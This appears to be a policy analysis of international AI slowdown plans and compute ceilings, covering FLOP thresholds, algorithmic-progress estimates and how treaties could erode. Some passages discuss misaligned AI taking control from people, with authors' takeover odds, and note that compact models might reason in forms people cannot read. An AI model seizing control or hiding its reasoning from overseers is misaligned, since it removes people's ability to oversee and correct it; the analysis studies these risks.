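Plan S, the scenario's stricter alternative, resembles MIRI's treaty. A new American president seeks a global moratorium, and China agrees. Governments ban research into better algorithms and check that chips aren't running large training jobs. Existing models stay in use, and the available usage roughly doubles because chips no longer have to train new ones. AI research becomes as disreputable as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold.

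Hamamoto reports that the authors are "sympathetic to Plan S" and think it might be better than Plan A. It is simpler, so inexpert regulators would be less likely to get it wrong. They prefer Plan A because they think a Plan S shutdown could collapse within about a decade, and the race would then restart with less safety research done. But they expect Plan A to be fragile too, and this argument counts against Plan S only if the shutdown wouldn't last much longer than Plan A, or if people made little use of the extra time.

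Another alternative restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve slowly. In the AI Futures Project's launch discussion, a contributor calls it "Plan A*" and estimates that it could buy 15–30 years in many cases. One of the authors considers it one of about five plans that can compete with Plan A. The three plans make different assumptions about what drives progress:

| Plan | Chips | Algorithms | What the plan assumes |
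|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grow enormously | Published, with the most dangerous work banned | Larger training runs can raise capability safely while algorithms improve slowly |
| S | No large training runs | Research banned | Either more compute or better algorithms could produce dangerous AI |
| A* | Supply heavily restricted | Continue to improve | Better algorithms need chips for experiments, so scarce chips slow them down |

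*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, makes the strongest case for holding back chips. It calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 under Plan A, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without the deal, so one that would have taken a year could be over in two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and could be over in less than a day.

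The threat of destroying chips is supposed to prevent this, but it might not be credible. In a nuclear standoff, a country holds back because its rival would retaliate. China might likewise hold back from destroying American data centres because it would lose its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China might therefore hesitate, and a delay of a few days could be fatal.

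Forethought would first freeze hardware and raise capabilities slowly through software, because governments could add chips later if that proved safer but would be reluctant to destroy chips they already had. However, better software leaks to secret projects. This approach may also produce AI that is harder to oversee, because compact models might reason in a form that people can't read, while a larger model could reach the same ability with readable reasoning.

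The choice between Plan A and Plan A* depends on how much limited compute would slow automated AI research, which is disputed. If automated researchers need many experiments, Plan A's building programme would remove one of the best natural limits on self-improvement, whereas Plan A* would gain less time if AI labour can largely replace experiments.

### Who decides what is too dangerous?

In Plan A, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that can learn on the job from small amounts of data. The method could be very profitable, but regulators judge a model's safety by testing it before release, and this kind could acquire new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The two countries' leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

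*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that this isn't a decision procedure. Agreements between states usually narrow the ways they can settle a dispute, as the World Trade Organization's rules were supposed to do, but Plan A gives each country the means to wreck the other's economy and then leaves disagreements to bargaining power. There is also no clear signal of a violation. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

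One author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author also argued that public research and the threat to chips would improve on the present situation even without formal procedures. That may be true once a deal exists, but the critic argued that governments might refuse to sign one with so little protection.

A compute ceiling would avoid much of this dispute, because both countries could check how many FLOP a training run used. But the Chinese company could still use the method in a training run below the ceiling, unless the treaty also restricted research. Plan A's approach is better at catching dangers that have little to do with the size of a training run.

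Séb Krier, who has worked on AI policy for the UK government, criticised the plan for giving a "cadre of elites" the power to decide which research is allowed. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous work, and that anyone could inspect the evidence. It describes ten extra years for companies and governments to learn by trial and error. However, the fewer methods regulators ban, the more the slowdown depends on companies choosing to do less research on algorithms.

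### Would publication slow the search for better algorithms?

The authors expect companies to invest less in algorithms if competitors can copy every discovery. A critic in the launch discussion doubts this, because researchers have made many of AI's most important advances without keeping them secret. Google published the transformer, for example, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. The critic would punish researchers for sharing new methods and, if possible, ban new AI laboratories, because someone might otherwise publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI.

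One author replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another participant argued that secrecy wouldn't keep the deal stable either, because if American and Chinese officials both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could use it without the other knowing.

The danger of publication depends on how much compute new algorithms need. One participant claims that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a small group would gain little from reading about it. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains came from methods that work best in large training runs, which supports this claim. But a country that broke the deal would have large data centres and could immediately use every published method that regulators had banned. Plan A prefers to regulate compute because nobody can take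 back an algorithm, which is also a reason not to publish dangerous ones.

Regulators might also be too slow. Another commenter imagines an American agency with 200 staff, busy with complaints about bias and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish, while companies copy a risky training method from India. By the time the agency objects, everyone is using the method. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and would trust governments more to control chips and chipmaking equipment.

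This commenter suggests dismantling the chip supply chain altogether, because countries might need 10–20 years to rebuild it, which would make a collapse of the deal less dangerous. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had advanced AI.

### The authors' own odds

The authors think Plan A is unlikely to happen. In the figures Hamamoto reports, the last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors. The other estimates are Lifland's medians, which assume that the United States starts attempting each plan in early 2029. "Takeover" means that misaligned AI takes control from people.

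| Plan | What happens | Years from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of the plan happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down together | 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI projects and uses its lead for safety | 2–3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
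| C | The leading company uses some of its lead for safety | 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover differ widely for the race, where Kokotajlo gives 10% and Greenblatt 55%. Their estimates for Plan A are closer, from 70% to 81%. Greenblatt (2025) earlier estimated a takeover risk of only 7% for a similar plan with ten years of international cooperation.

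Lifland still estimates a 28% chance of takeover under Plan A. The reply to Porter gives about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040. If both estimates are right, at least four in ten of the cases where the deal fails in this way must end without a takeover. That would be surprising if Forethought is right about how dangerous the extra chips would be.

Lifland's table gives numbers that favor a slowdown over a race. It has no row for Plan S, so it gives none that favor continuing past automated research over stopping before it.

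## How far below today's frontier would the ceiling sit?

Both MIRI's and Miotti's drafts set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP. The largest training run on public record used about 500 times that much compute, and the leading models of 2026 probably used about 1,000 times the ceiling. The difference in ability would be smaller than these ratios suggest, because newer methods get much more out of each operation.

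### Ceilings and models on one scale

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or proposed limit | Multiple of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins (MIRI) | 0.01 |
| 10^23 | Post-training limit (MIRI); limit outside a joint laboratory (Bilge) | 0.1 |
| 10^24 | Ceiling (MIRI, Miotti) | 1 |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, open | 2.5 |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1, open | 4 |
| 5 × 10^24 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, open | 5 |
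| 9.4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, open | 9.4 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 21 |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | Limit for the joint laboratory (Bilge) | 25 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, open | 38 |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 | 150 |
| 5 × 10^26 | xAI's Grok 4 | 500 |
| About 10^27 | Claude Mythos (a guess); ceiling (Aguirre) | 1,000 |

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B come from MIRI, and those for GPT-4, Llama and Claude Opus 4 from Epoch AI. The V4 figures follow from the 6 × P × D rule. DeepSeek gives V4-Pro 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens, so pre-training took at least

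6 × (49 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Estimates are least certain at the top of the scale. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, frontier companies have stopped reporting the size of their models, so outsiders have to work from hardware, cost or test scores. The least certain estimates in Epoch AI's database could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, from 2025. The figure for Mythos is Greenblatt's speculation, based on how much compute Anthropic has. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, finds that 10^27 FLOP is roughly in line with the long-term trend.

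Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Extending that growth from Grok 4 gives a run of almost 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, or almost 5,000 times the ceiling. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, it would need about three months for a run of that size, which is therefore feasible, but near the limit for any single site. The same data centre could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour.

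Compute ratios are a poor guide to ability. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute, yet MIRI described both as near the frontier in 2025, when GPT-4 no longer was. Open models also trail closed ones by less than their compute suggests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the best open model for cyberattack and defence, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is only six to seven months behind the best closed models. A new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would therefore be much better than models trained with the same compute a few years ago, though still well behind the frontier.

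If Greenblatt's guess is right, the frontier has already reached Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP.

### What scaling laws leave out

Scaling laws look like the natural way to choose a number. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, provided that the developer divides the compute well between model size and data:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

By this formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times the compute, roughly the gap between 10^24 FLOP and the present frontier, lowers it by 29%. But nobody knows how far the loss must fall before a model that can write experiment code can also choose good experiments.

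MIRI mentions two ways to relate loss to ability. One, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed in 2023, uses loss to estimate how much text an ideal judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. A model whose writing passes for a researcher's over the length of a whole paper could presumably do that researcher's job. But a model might be able to do the job long before it can imitate people that well. The method therefore gives an amount of compute that should be enough for automated research, but a ceiling has to be below the smallest amount that could be enough.

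The other way is to find a benchmark whose scores rise predictably with compute. The benchmark must also represent real research, which good general scores don't guarantee, as the TASTE results showed.

Scaling laws also assume that training methods and data stay the same. OpenAI tried the conventional approach of using more pre-training to get a better model with GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 3.6 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each earlier GPT had taken roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and continuing that pattern would have required 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5, but OpenAI found cheaper ways to improve performance.

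MIRI thinks better predictions might be possible once a halt had stopped progress in algorithms and data. Researchers could then train a series of small permitted models and measure how the models' research skills grew with compute. They would still have to extrapolate beyond the ceiling, and an ability that appears suddenly would not show up in the smaller models. A treaty's first ceiling would have to be a judgement in any case.

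### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. Since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and MIRI thinks setting the ceiling too high is much worse than setting it too low, it puts the ceiling far below the frontier. This is a good argument for a margin, but it doesn't determine the margin's size, because the same reasoning would support 10^23 FLOP or 10^25.

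The ceiling also depends on how close existing models are to dangerous abilities. When MIRI explained its choice in 2025, AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. There were also anecdotes of AI speeding up work inside the companies, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR's study of Anthropic has since provided much stronger evidence of such speedups in research. If models trained with about 10^27 FLOP can substantially speed up AI research, a ceiling near 10^27 leaves little or no margin. But this evidence covers only models trained with the most compute, and it does little to show whether a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be dangerous.

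MIRI also allowed for a delay of one to two years before the agreement took effect, and one of those years has already passed. Algorithms and data would improve in the meantime. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the proposal would produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote it. MIRI's proposed ceiling is therefore less strict than it looks.

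A higher ceiling would be easier to monitor. MIRI notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips. Either would take about a month at 40% of peak speed. The smaller run would cost about $1 million, whereas Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. Only a few companies and governments can spend hundreds of millions on one model, but many companies and some universities can spend a million. Epoch AI expects only about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, while MIRI had already counted 50 to 100 above 10^24 in mid-2025. MIRI says it chose not to give ease of monitoring much weight.

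The choice also depends on what the ceiling is for. Someone who worries about AI taking jobs might want to stop every improvement on existing models, since even a slightly better one could displace more people. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, and it hopes the dangerous level is some way above the present frontier. It still recommends a ceiling below the frontier, because it doesn't know how large the gap is. The gap is smaller for a treaty meant to stop at automated AI research, which would come before superintelligence.

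### Sixteen chips for two years, or five

MIRI's claim that 16 H100 chips, the most its draft allows outside monitored facilities, would need 730 days to reach the ceiling is correct at full speed:

16 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days.

Training doesn't reach the chips' peak speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. At 40% of peak speed, which is more typical, the run would take five years.

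| Amount of training | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, the post-training limit | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling | 2 years | 5 years |

H100s perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the draft would count the two equally. A developer who could train in 8-bit would therefore reach the ceiling in about half the time, or two and a half years at 40% utilization.

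Epoch AI calculates that an ordinary developer shouldn't plan a run of more than about nine months, because waiting for improved chips and methods would give a better result. This wouldn't apply to someone breaking a successful treaty, since a halt on research would leave few improvements to wait for. Even so, a five-year run is long enough for a worker to talk or an inspector to notice. The limit on unmonitored clusters therefore protects the ceiling well, as long as people obey the limit.

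A modest violation of about 107 chips, running at 40% of peak speed, would be enough to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in nine months. At MIRI's 2025 price of $500,000 for 16, the chips would cost around $3.3 million, and they would fit in a small room. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips, and it worries more about large hidden ones. Lowering the ceiling wouldn't stop a hidden cluster unless inspectors found it. Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would complete about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, 60 times the ceiling and about three times the training compute of GPT-4.

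### Three ways to choose the level

Governments could set the ceiling well below the frontier, as MIRI proposes, or at the frontier, so that nobody trains a larger model than those that already exist. They could also set it at the largest model that tests have shown cannot automate AI research.

A ceiling at the frontier would be easier to accept, because developers could still replace their models, and easier to monitor, because a run of 10^27 FLOP would keep 100,000 H100s busy for almost ten months at 40% of peak speed. But it would leave no margin for better methods. If a company matched the compute of its best model a year later, using improved techniques, it would probably get a more capable model. Governments would also have to learn how much compute the largest models took, which companies now keep secret. And if negotiators announced that the ceiling would match the largest existing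 model, every developer would have a reason to start its largest possible run before the agreement was signed.

The test-based rule would permit about the same amount today, or more. In October 2026, Epoch AI said that AI could not yet automate AI research. Its *Our latest work* reports that in November it gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Those results are good evidence against full automation now, but weaker evidence about what the same models could do with better tools or more post-training.

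The rule would also work only if evaluators had good access to the models and the companies, and even METR's access to Anthropic had limits. According to a summary of METR's study on the website Globaia, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety work and making models more capable. A more basic problem is that the ceiling would rise each time a larger model proved unable to automate research, until the rule allowed someone to train one that could.

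Tests could still help if governments used them as a starting point and subtracted a margin. Suppose that evaluators agree that models trained with 10^27 FLOP can't yet automate research, and that the treaty will take two years to stop algorithmic progress. At a threefold gain each year, better methods would require dividing by 9. Heim and Koessler's estimate that post-training can add as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would require dividing again:

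10^27 ÷ (9 × 5) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

10^27 ÷ (9 × 20) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

With the more recent estimate of a tenfold gain each year, the results are 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^23. By this rough method, MIRI's 10^24 is reasonable if the faster estimate is right, and about 6 to 20 times stricter than necessary if the slower one is. The method doesn't account for abilities that tests miss, or for secret progress after the treaty begins. It also counts some improvements twice if the measured gain in algorithms includes better post-training. It is still useful for identifying the facts negotiators would have to argue about.

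### What a wrong number would cost

If the ceiling is too high, someone may lawfully train a model that can automate AI research. Governments would then have to control that model's use as well. All three rules carry this risk, but it is smallest with a ceiling well below the frontier.

If the ceiling is too low, people lose the benefits of models that would have been safe. IFP says a slowdown could delay benefits such as faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. MIRI accepts that too low a figure would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". Continuing to use existing models and exempting fields such as medicine would reduce that loss.

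The exemptions would cover only part of what science gains from AI, because researchers now rely heavily on general models. Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged help from language models, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In mathematics, the share acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Some of that growth came from people learning to use the models they already had, but if a treaty had stopped frontier training at the end of 2025, mathematicians would have had only that year's models.

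A low ceiling would also prohibit training some models weaker than those already available. A university could download DeepSeek-V4-Pro and use it freely, but could not train a new model half as large on the same data, even if the new model were less capable. Governments without a frontier company would lose the chance to build an independent model, while American and Chinese companies kept their existing models.

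The usual defence of a low ceiling is that governments can raise it later but can't undo the creation of a dangerous model. Some of the losses from delay are permanent too, such as the deaths of patients before a treatment arrives. How much delay is justified depends on how likely and how bad the catastrophe is. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as MIRI believes, years of lost medical progress are worth accepting. Someone who expects automated research to bring only a modest acceleration would choose a much higher ceiling, or none.

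### Why post-training needs its own limit

If the limit covered only pre-training, a developer could stop pre-training at 10^24 FLOP and then continue with ten times as much reinforcement learning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore proposes capping post-training at 10^23 FLOP, and counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training.

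Those older models are the bigger concern, because the most capable of them may have taken 1,000 times as much compute to train as the ceiling allows. Further reinforcement learning could improve them considerably. Epoch AI reports that the best scores on its capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The difference is partly due to the extra compute reasoning models use to answer each question, but they learned to use it well through reinforcement learning. Stanford HAI also sees promise in post-training and better data for small models, citing OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has almost 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4.

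A limit of 10^23 FLOP would still allow a good deal of reinforcement learning. For each token in an attempt, a model performs about two operations per active parameter to write it and six more to learn from it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that makes

8 × (49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

The limit would therefore cover about 255 billion tokens, or 25 million attempts at tasks that take 10,000 tokens each. That is plenty for correcting faults or adapting the model to a company's needs. Given good training tasks, it might also be enough to improve the model's research skills considerably.

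The limit is also harder to enforce than the ceiling, because 16 unmonitored chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months. The draft gives some protection by capping an unmonitored cluster's fast memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would fill 1,600 gigabytes at 8 bits each, before counting the extra memory that training requires. V4-Flash's 284 billion parameters would take up only 284 gigabytes, so a small group could retrain it at length without owning enough chips to require inspection.

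## Would partial automation below the ceiling erode it?

Partial automation would probably erode the ceiling unless governments also slowed research. Better algorithms and data keep raising what a model can do with a given amount of training compute, and models trained below the ceiling can help find those improvements well before they can do a researcher's whole job. Even if everyone obeyed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, each year's new models could come closer to automating AI research.

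Two numbers determine how long the ceiling keeps working. The margin is the compute needed to train an automated researcher with today's methods, divided by the ceiling. The yearly gain is the factor by which better methods reduce that compute each year. The breach comes when a lawful training run can produce an automated researcher:

years until breach = ln(margin) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If an automated researcher would take 10^26 FLOP today, a ceiling of 10^24 has a margin of 100. That margin lasts 4.2 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, 2 years if it falls tenfold, and 1.1 years if it falls sixtyfold. If AI help doubles the pace of research, two years of gains arrive in one, and each of these periods halves.

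Lowering the ceiling extends the margin only in proportion to the logarithm of the reduction. Cutting it to 10^23 FLOP would add 2.1 years at the threefold rate, but only about seven months at the sixtyfold rate. Slowing research has a larger effect, since the margin lasts ten times as long if research goes a tenth as fast.

### Threefold or sixtyfold?

Barnett cites estimates that efficiency improves between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. The low figure comes from a 2024 study by researchers at Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University, who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year.

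Two other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a finding that efficiency among open models improved threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The second is based on the price of running models, not the compute used to train them, so it supports this estimate less than the similar figures suggest.

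The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with more models was about 60-fold.

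The results for single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so neither figure is precise. Scher's own estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 200. One direct comparison supports a high figure. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese open model, outperformed a larger Qwen model from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace of roughly 40-fold a year.

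Critics of the method replied that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data, and that newer models use more computation on each answer. But one of them forecast that the compute needed to match one recent model's score would fall about 13-fold in the following year, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the reduction is nearer 10-fold or 60-fold a year.

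Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, has also moved towards a higher figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, he guesses that the gain is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", mainly because companies rarely publish how much compute they use.

Scher's estimate is also limited to catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an ability falls once some model has it. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs, and they know that the goal is achievable. A ceiling, however, is supposed to prevent an ability that no model has yet. Without an automated researcher to copy, developers would have to discover the methods themselves, probably more slowly. If someone trained an automated researcher before the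 treaty or in breach of it, the sixtyfold rate would become relevant, and others might be able to reproduce it below the ceiling within a year or two.

### Help from models that already exist

Under a ceiling like MIRI's, people could keep using the frontier models that predate it, and those would be the best research assistants available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at AI research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

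Companies could run more copies of these models every year, even on the same chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates and concludes that the useful work AI does per unit of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. But extra copies can't do the tasks that still need people. In the paper's model, this limits the gain in research output to

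maximum speed-up = (1 − s)^(−2.56)

where s is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponent depends on how far progress on one task can make up for delay on another, and the paper uses a value that economists have used in models of AI and growth.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 5.9 |
| 90% | About 370 |

The first row uses the share that AI had reached at Anthropic by August 2026. The limit rises so steeply with AI's share of the research that the treaty's date matters a great deal. If governments signed when AI could do a quarter of the research, existing models could at most about double research output. If they signed when AI could do nine tenths, people would hardly slow the research, and a shortage of chips for experiments would probably become the main constraint.

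The share would also keep rising under a ceiling, because training compute is only one reason that models improve. The paper attributes 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons to better software. If only the software gains continued, horizons would double about every nine months instead of every four. Growth may be slower than that, since some of the software gains might have depended on larger training runs.

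Improvements can reach permitted models in three other ways. The first is that the models can reason for longer before they answer. On some benchmarks, early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times more pre-training compute. If governments had set a ceiling with a hundredfold margin in early 2024, this change would have cut the margin to tenfold. Today's models already have this advantage, so a treaty signed now would lose margin only to further improvements of this kind. Barnett notes that if dangerous amounts of inference need a lot of hardware, they may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

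The second way partial automation could erode the limit is by improving post-training. A limit of 10^23 FLOP restricts how much post-training developers can do, but not how well they do it. An earlier analysis that Epoch AI cites found that individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast post-training is improving overall. Anthropic once estimated the rate at threefold a year but gave no reasoning.

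Developers can also train a small model on a stronger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. A ceiling far below the frontier is therefore less protective than its FLOP limit implies, because models under the ceiling can recover much of what the old frontier models could do. But the technique mostly transfers abilities that the teacher already has. If no model could automate research when the treaty began, copying alone would be unlikely to produce one that could.

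### Would a ceiling slow the search for better methods?

All the high estimates of algorithmic progress come from years in which developers were also training increasingly large models. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model should be a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He suggests two explanations. Some methods may become more valuable as training runs grow, in which case a ceiling would hold back progress. Or most of the gain may come from better data, which a ceiling would do much less to stop.

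Gundlach and colleagues provide the main evidence for the first explanation. They estimate that pre-training became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer and from correcting how developers divide compute between a model's size and its training data. Both changes help more in larger runs. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny run by modern standards, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than computer hardware did.

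They illustrate the effect with a series of ever larger models that all use the same design, a transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. The apparent progress comes entirely from the growth in compute, so a ceiling would end it.

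Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. They add that limits could prevent discoveries as well as reduce their benefits, because a method that excels in large runs may look unremarkable in small ones. A researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 has described the opposite problem, that many ideas work in small tests but fail in large ones.

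This argument is weaker than it first appears for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. That is about 75 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues made their 2023 estimate, so developers would keep nearly all the benefit of the transformer. They could also test new ideas at the full permitted size. The ceiling would mainly block methods that help only in larger runs. Those methods would be of little use to anyone who obeyed the treaty, but they could matter a great deal if it collapsed.

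The experiments were also small. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the study extrapolated across roughly five orders of magnitude to get its results for 2023. It included no experiments on training data and did not cover reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the progress since.

Better data may be a more important source of efficiency gains than better methods. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) notes, as one sign of this, that two data-labelling companies were each earning around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI laboratories. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea by training small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using the same amounts of compute. Patel and Han chose one recipe and one dataset that they considered representative of each year from 2019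 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data was equivalent to 12 times more compute, and better methods to 3.7 times more. When they changed both together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year.

At that rate, a margin of 100 would last about ten years. Like research under a ceiling, the experiment holds compute fixed, but it uses 10^19 FLOP, 100,000 times less than MIRI's limit, and leaves out post-training and synthetic data. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same collection of web pages, and developers can't keep improving datasets indefinitely by selecting from a fixed collection.

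In a larger-scale comparison, Ho notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on a standard test of knowledge. He calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year, though some of this may come from training on stronger models' outputs.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Years a margin of 100 lasts | Years if research goes twice as fast |
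|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models on fixed compute, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | Two models with similar compute | 2–5 | 2.9–6.6 | 1.4–3.3 |
| 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Ho's later guess | All training | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

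The first two rows best approximate research under a ceiling, because they hold compute roughly constant. They suggest that a margin of 100 would last between three and ten years without extra help from AI. Faster progress in post-training would shorten that time.

Partial automation could erode the ceiling, since the ceiling still permits experiments that need little compute and are easy to score, and agents do best at these. Greenblatt has observed that past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by training small models on different datasets and comparing the results. Even partly automated research could therefore speed up progress on data well before AI could design a new kind of model.

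### What could slow the erosion?

Research restrictions address the cause of the erosion directly. If they cut the pace of progress to a tenth, a margin of 100 that would have lasted 4.2 years would last 42. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also sees a problem with secret state research. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research programmes, and a government without such a programme would still have to convince its rivals that it had none.

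The importance of data makes the restrictions harder to write. Governments could forbid work on new training algorithms with limited effect on other industries. But if most progress comes from choosing, cleaning and generating training data, the restrictions would have to cover that too, and search companies, hospitals and statistical agencies do similar work for other purposes. MIRI says its agreement would limit improvements in data quality only "to some extent".

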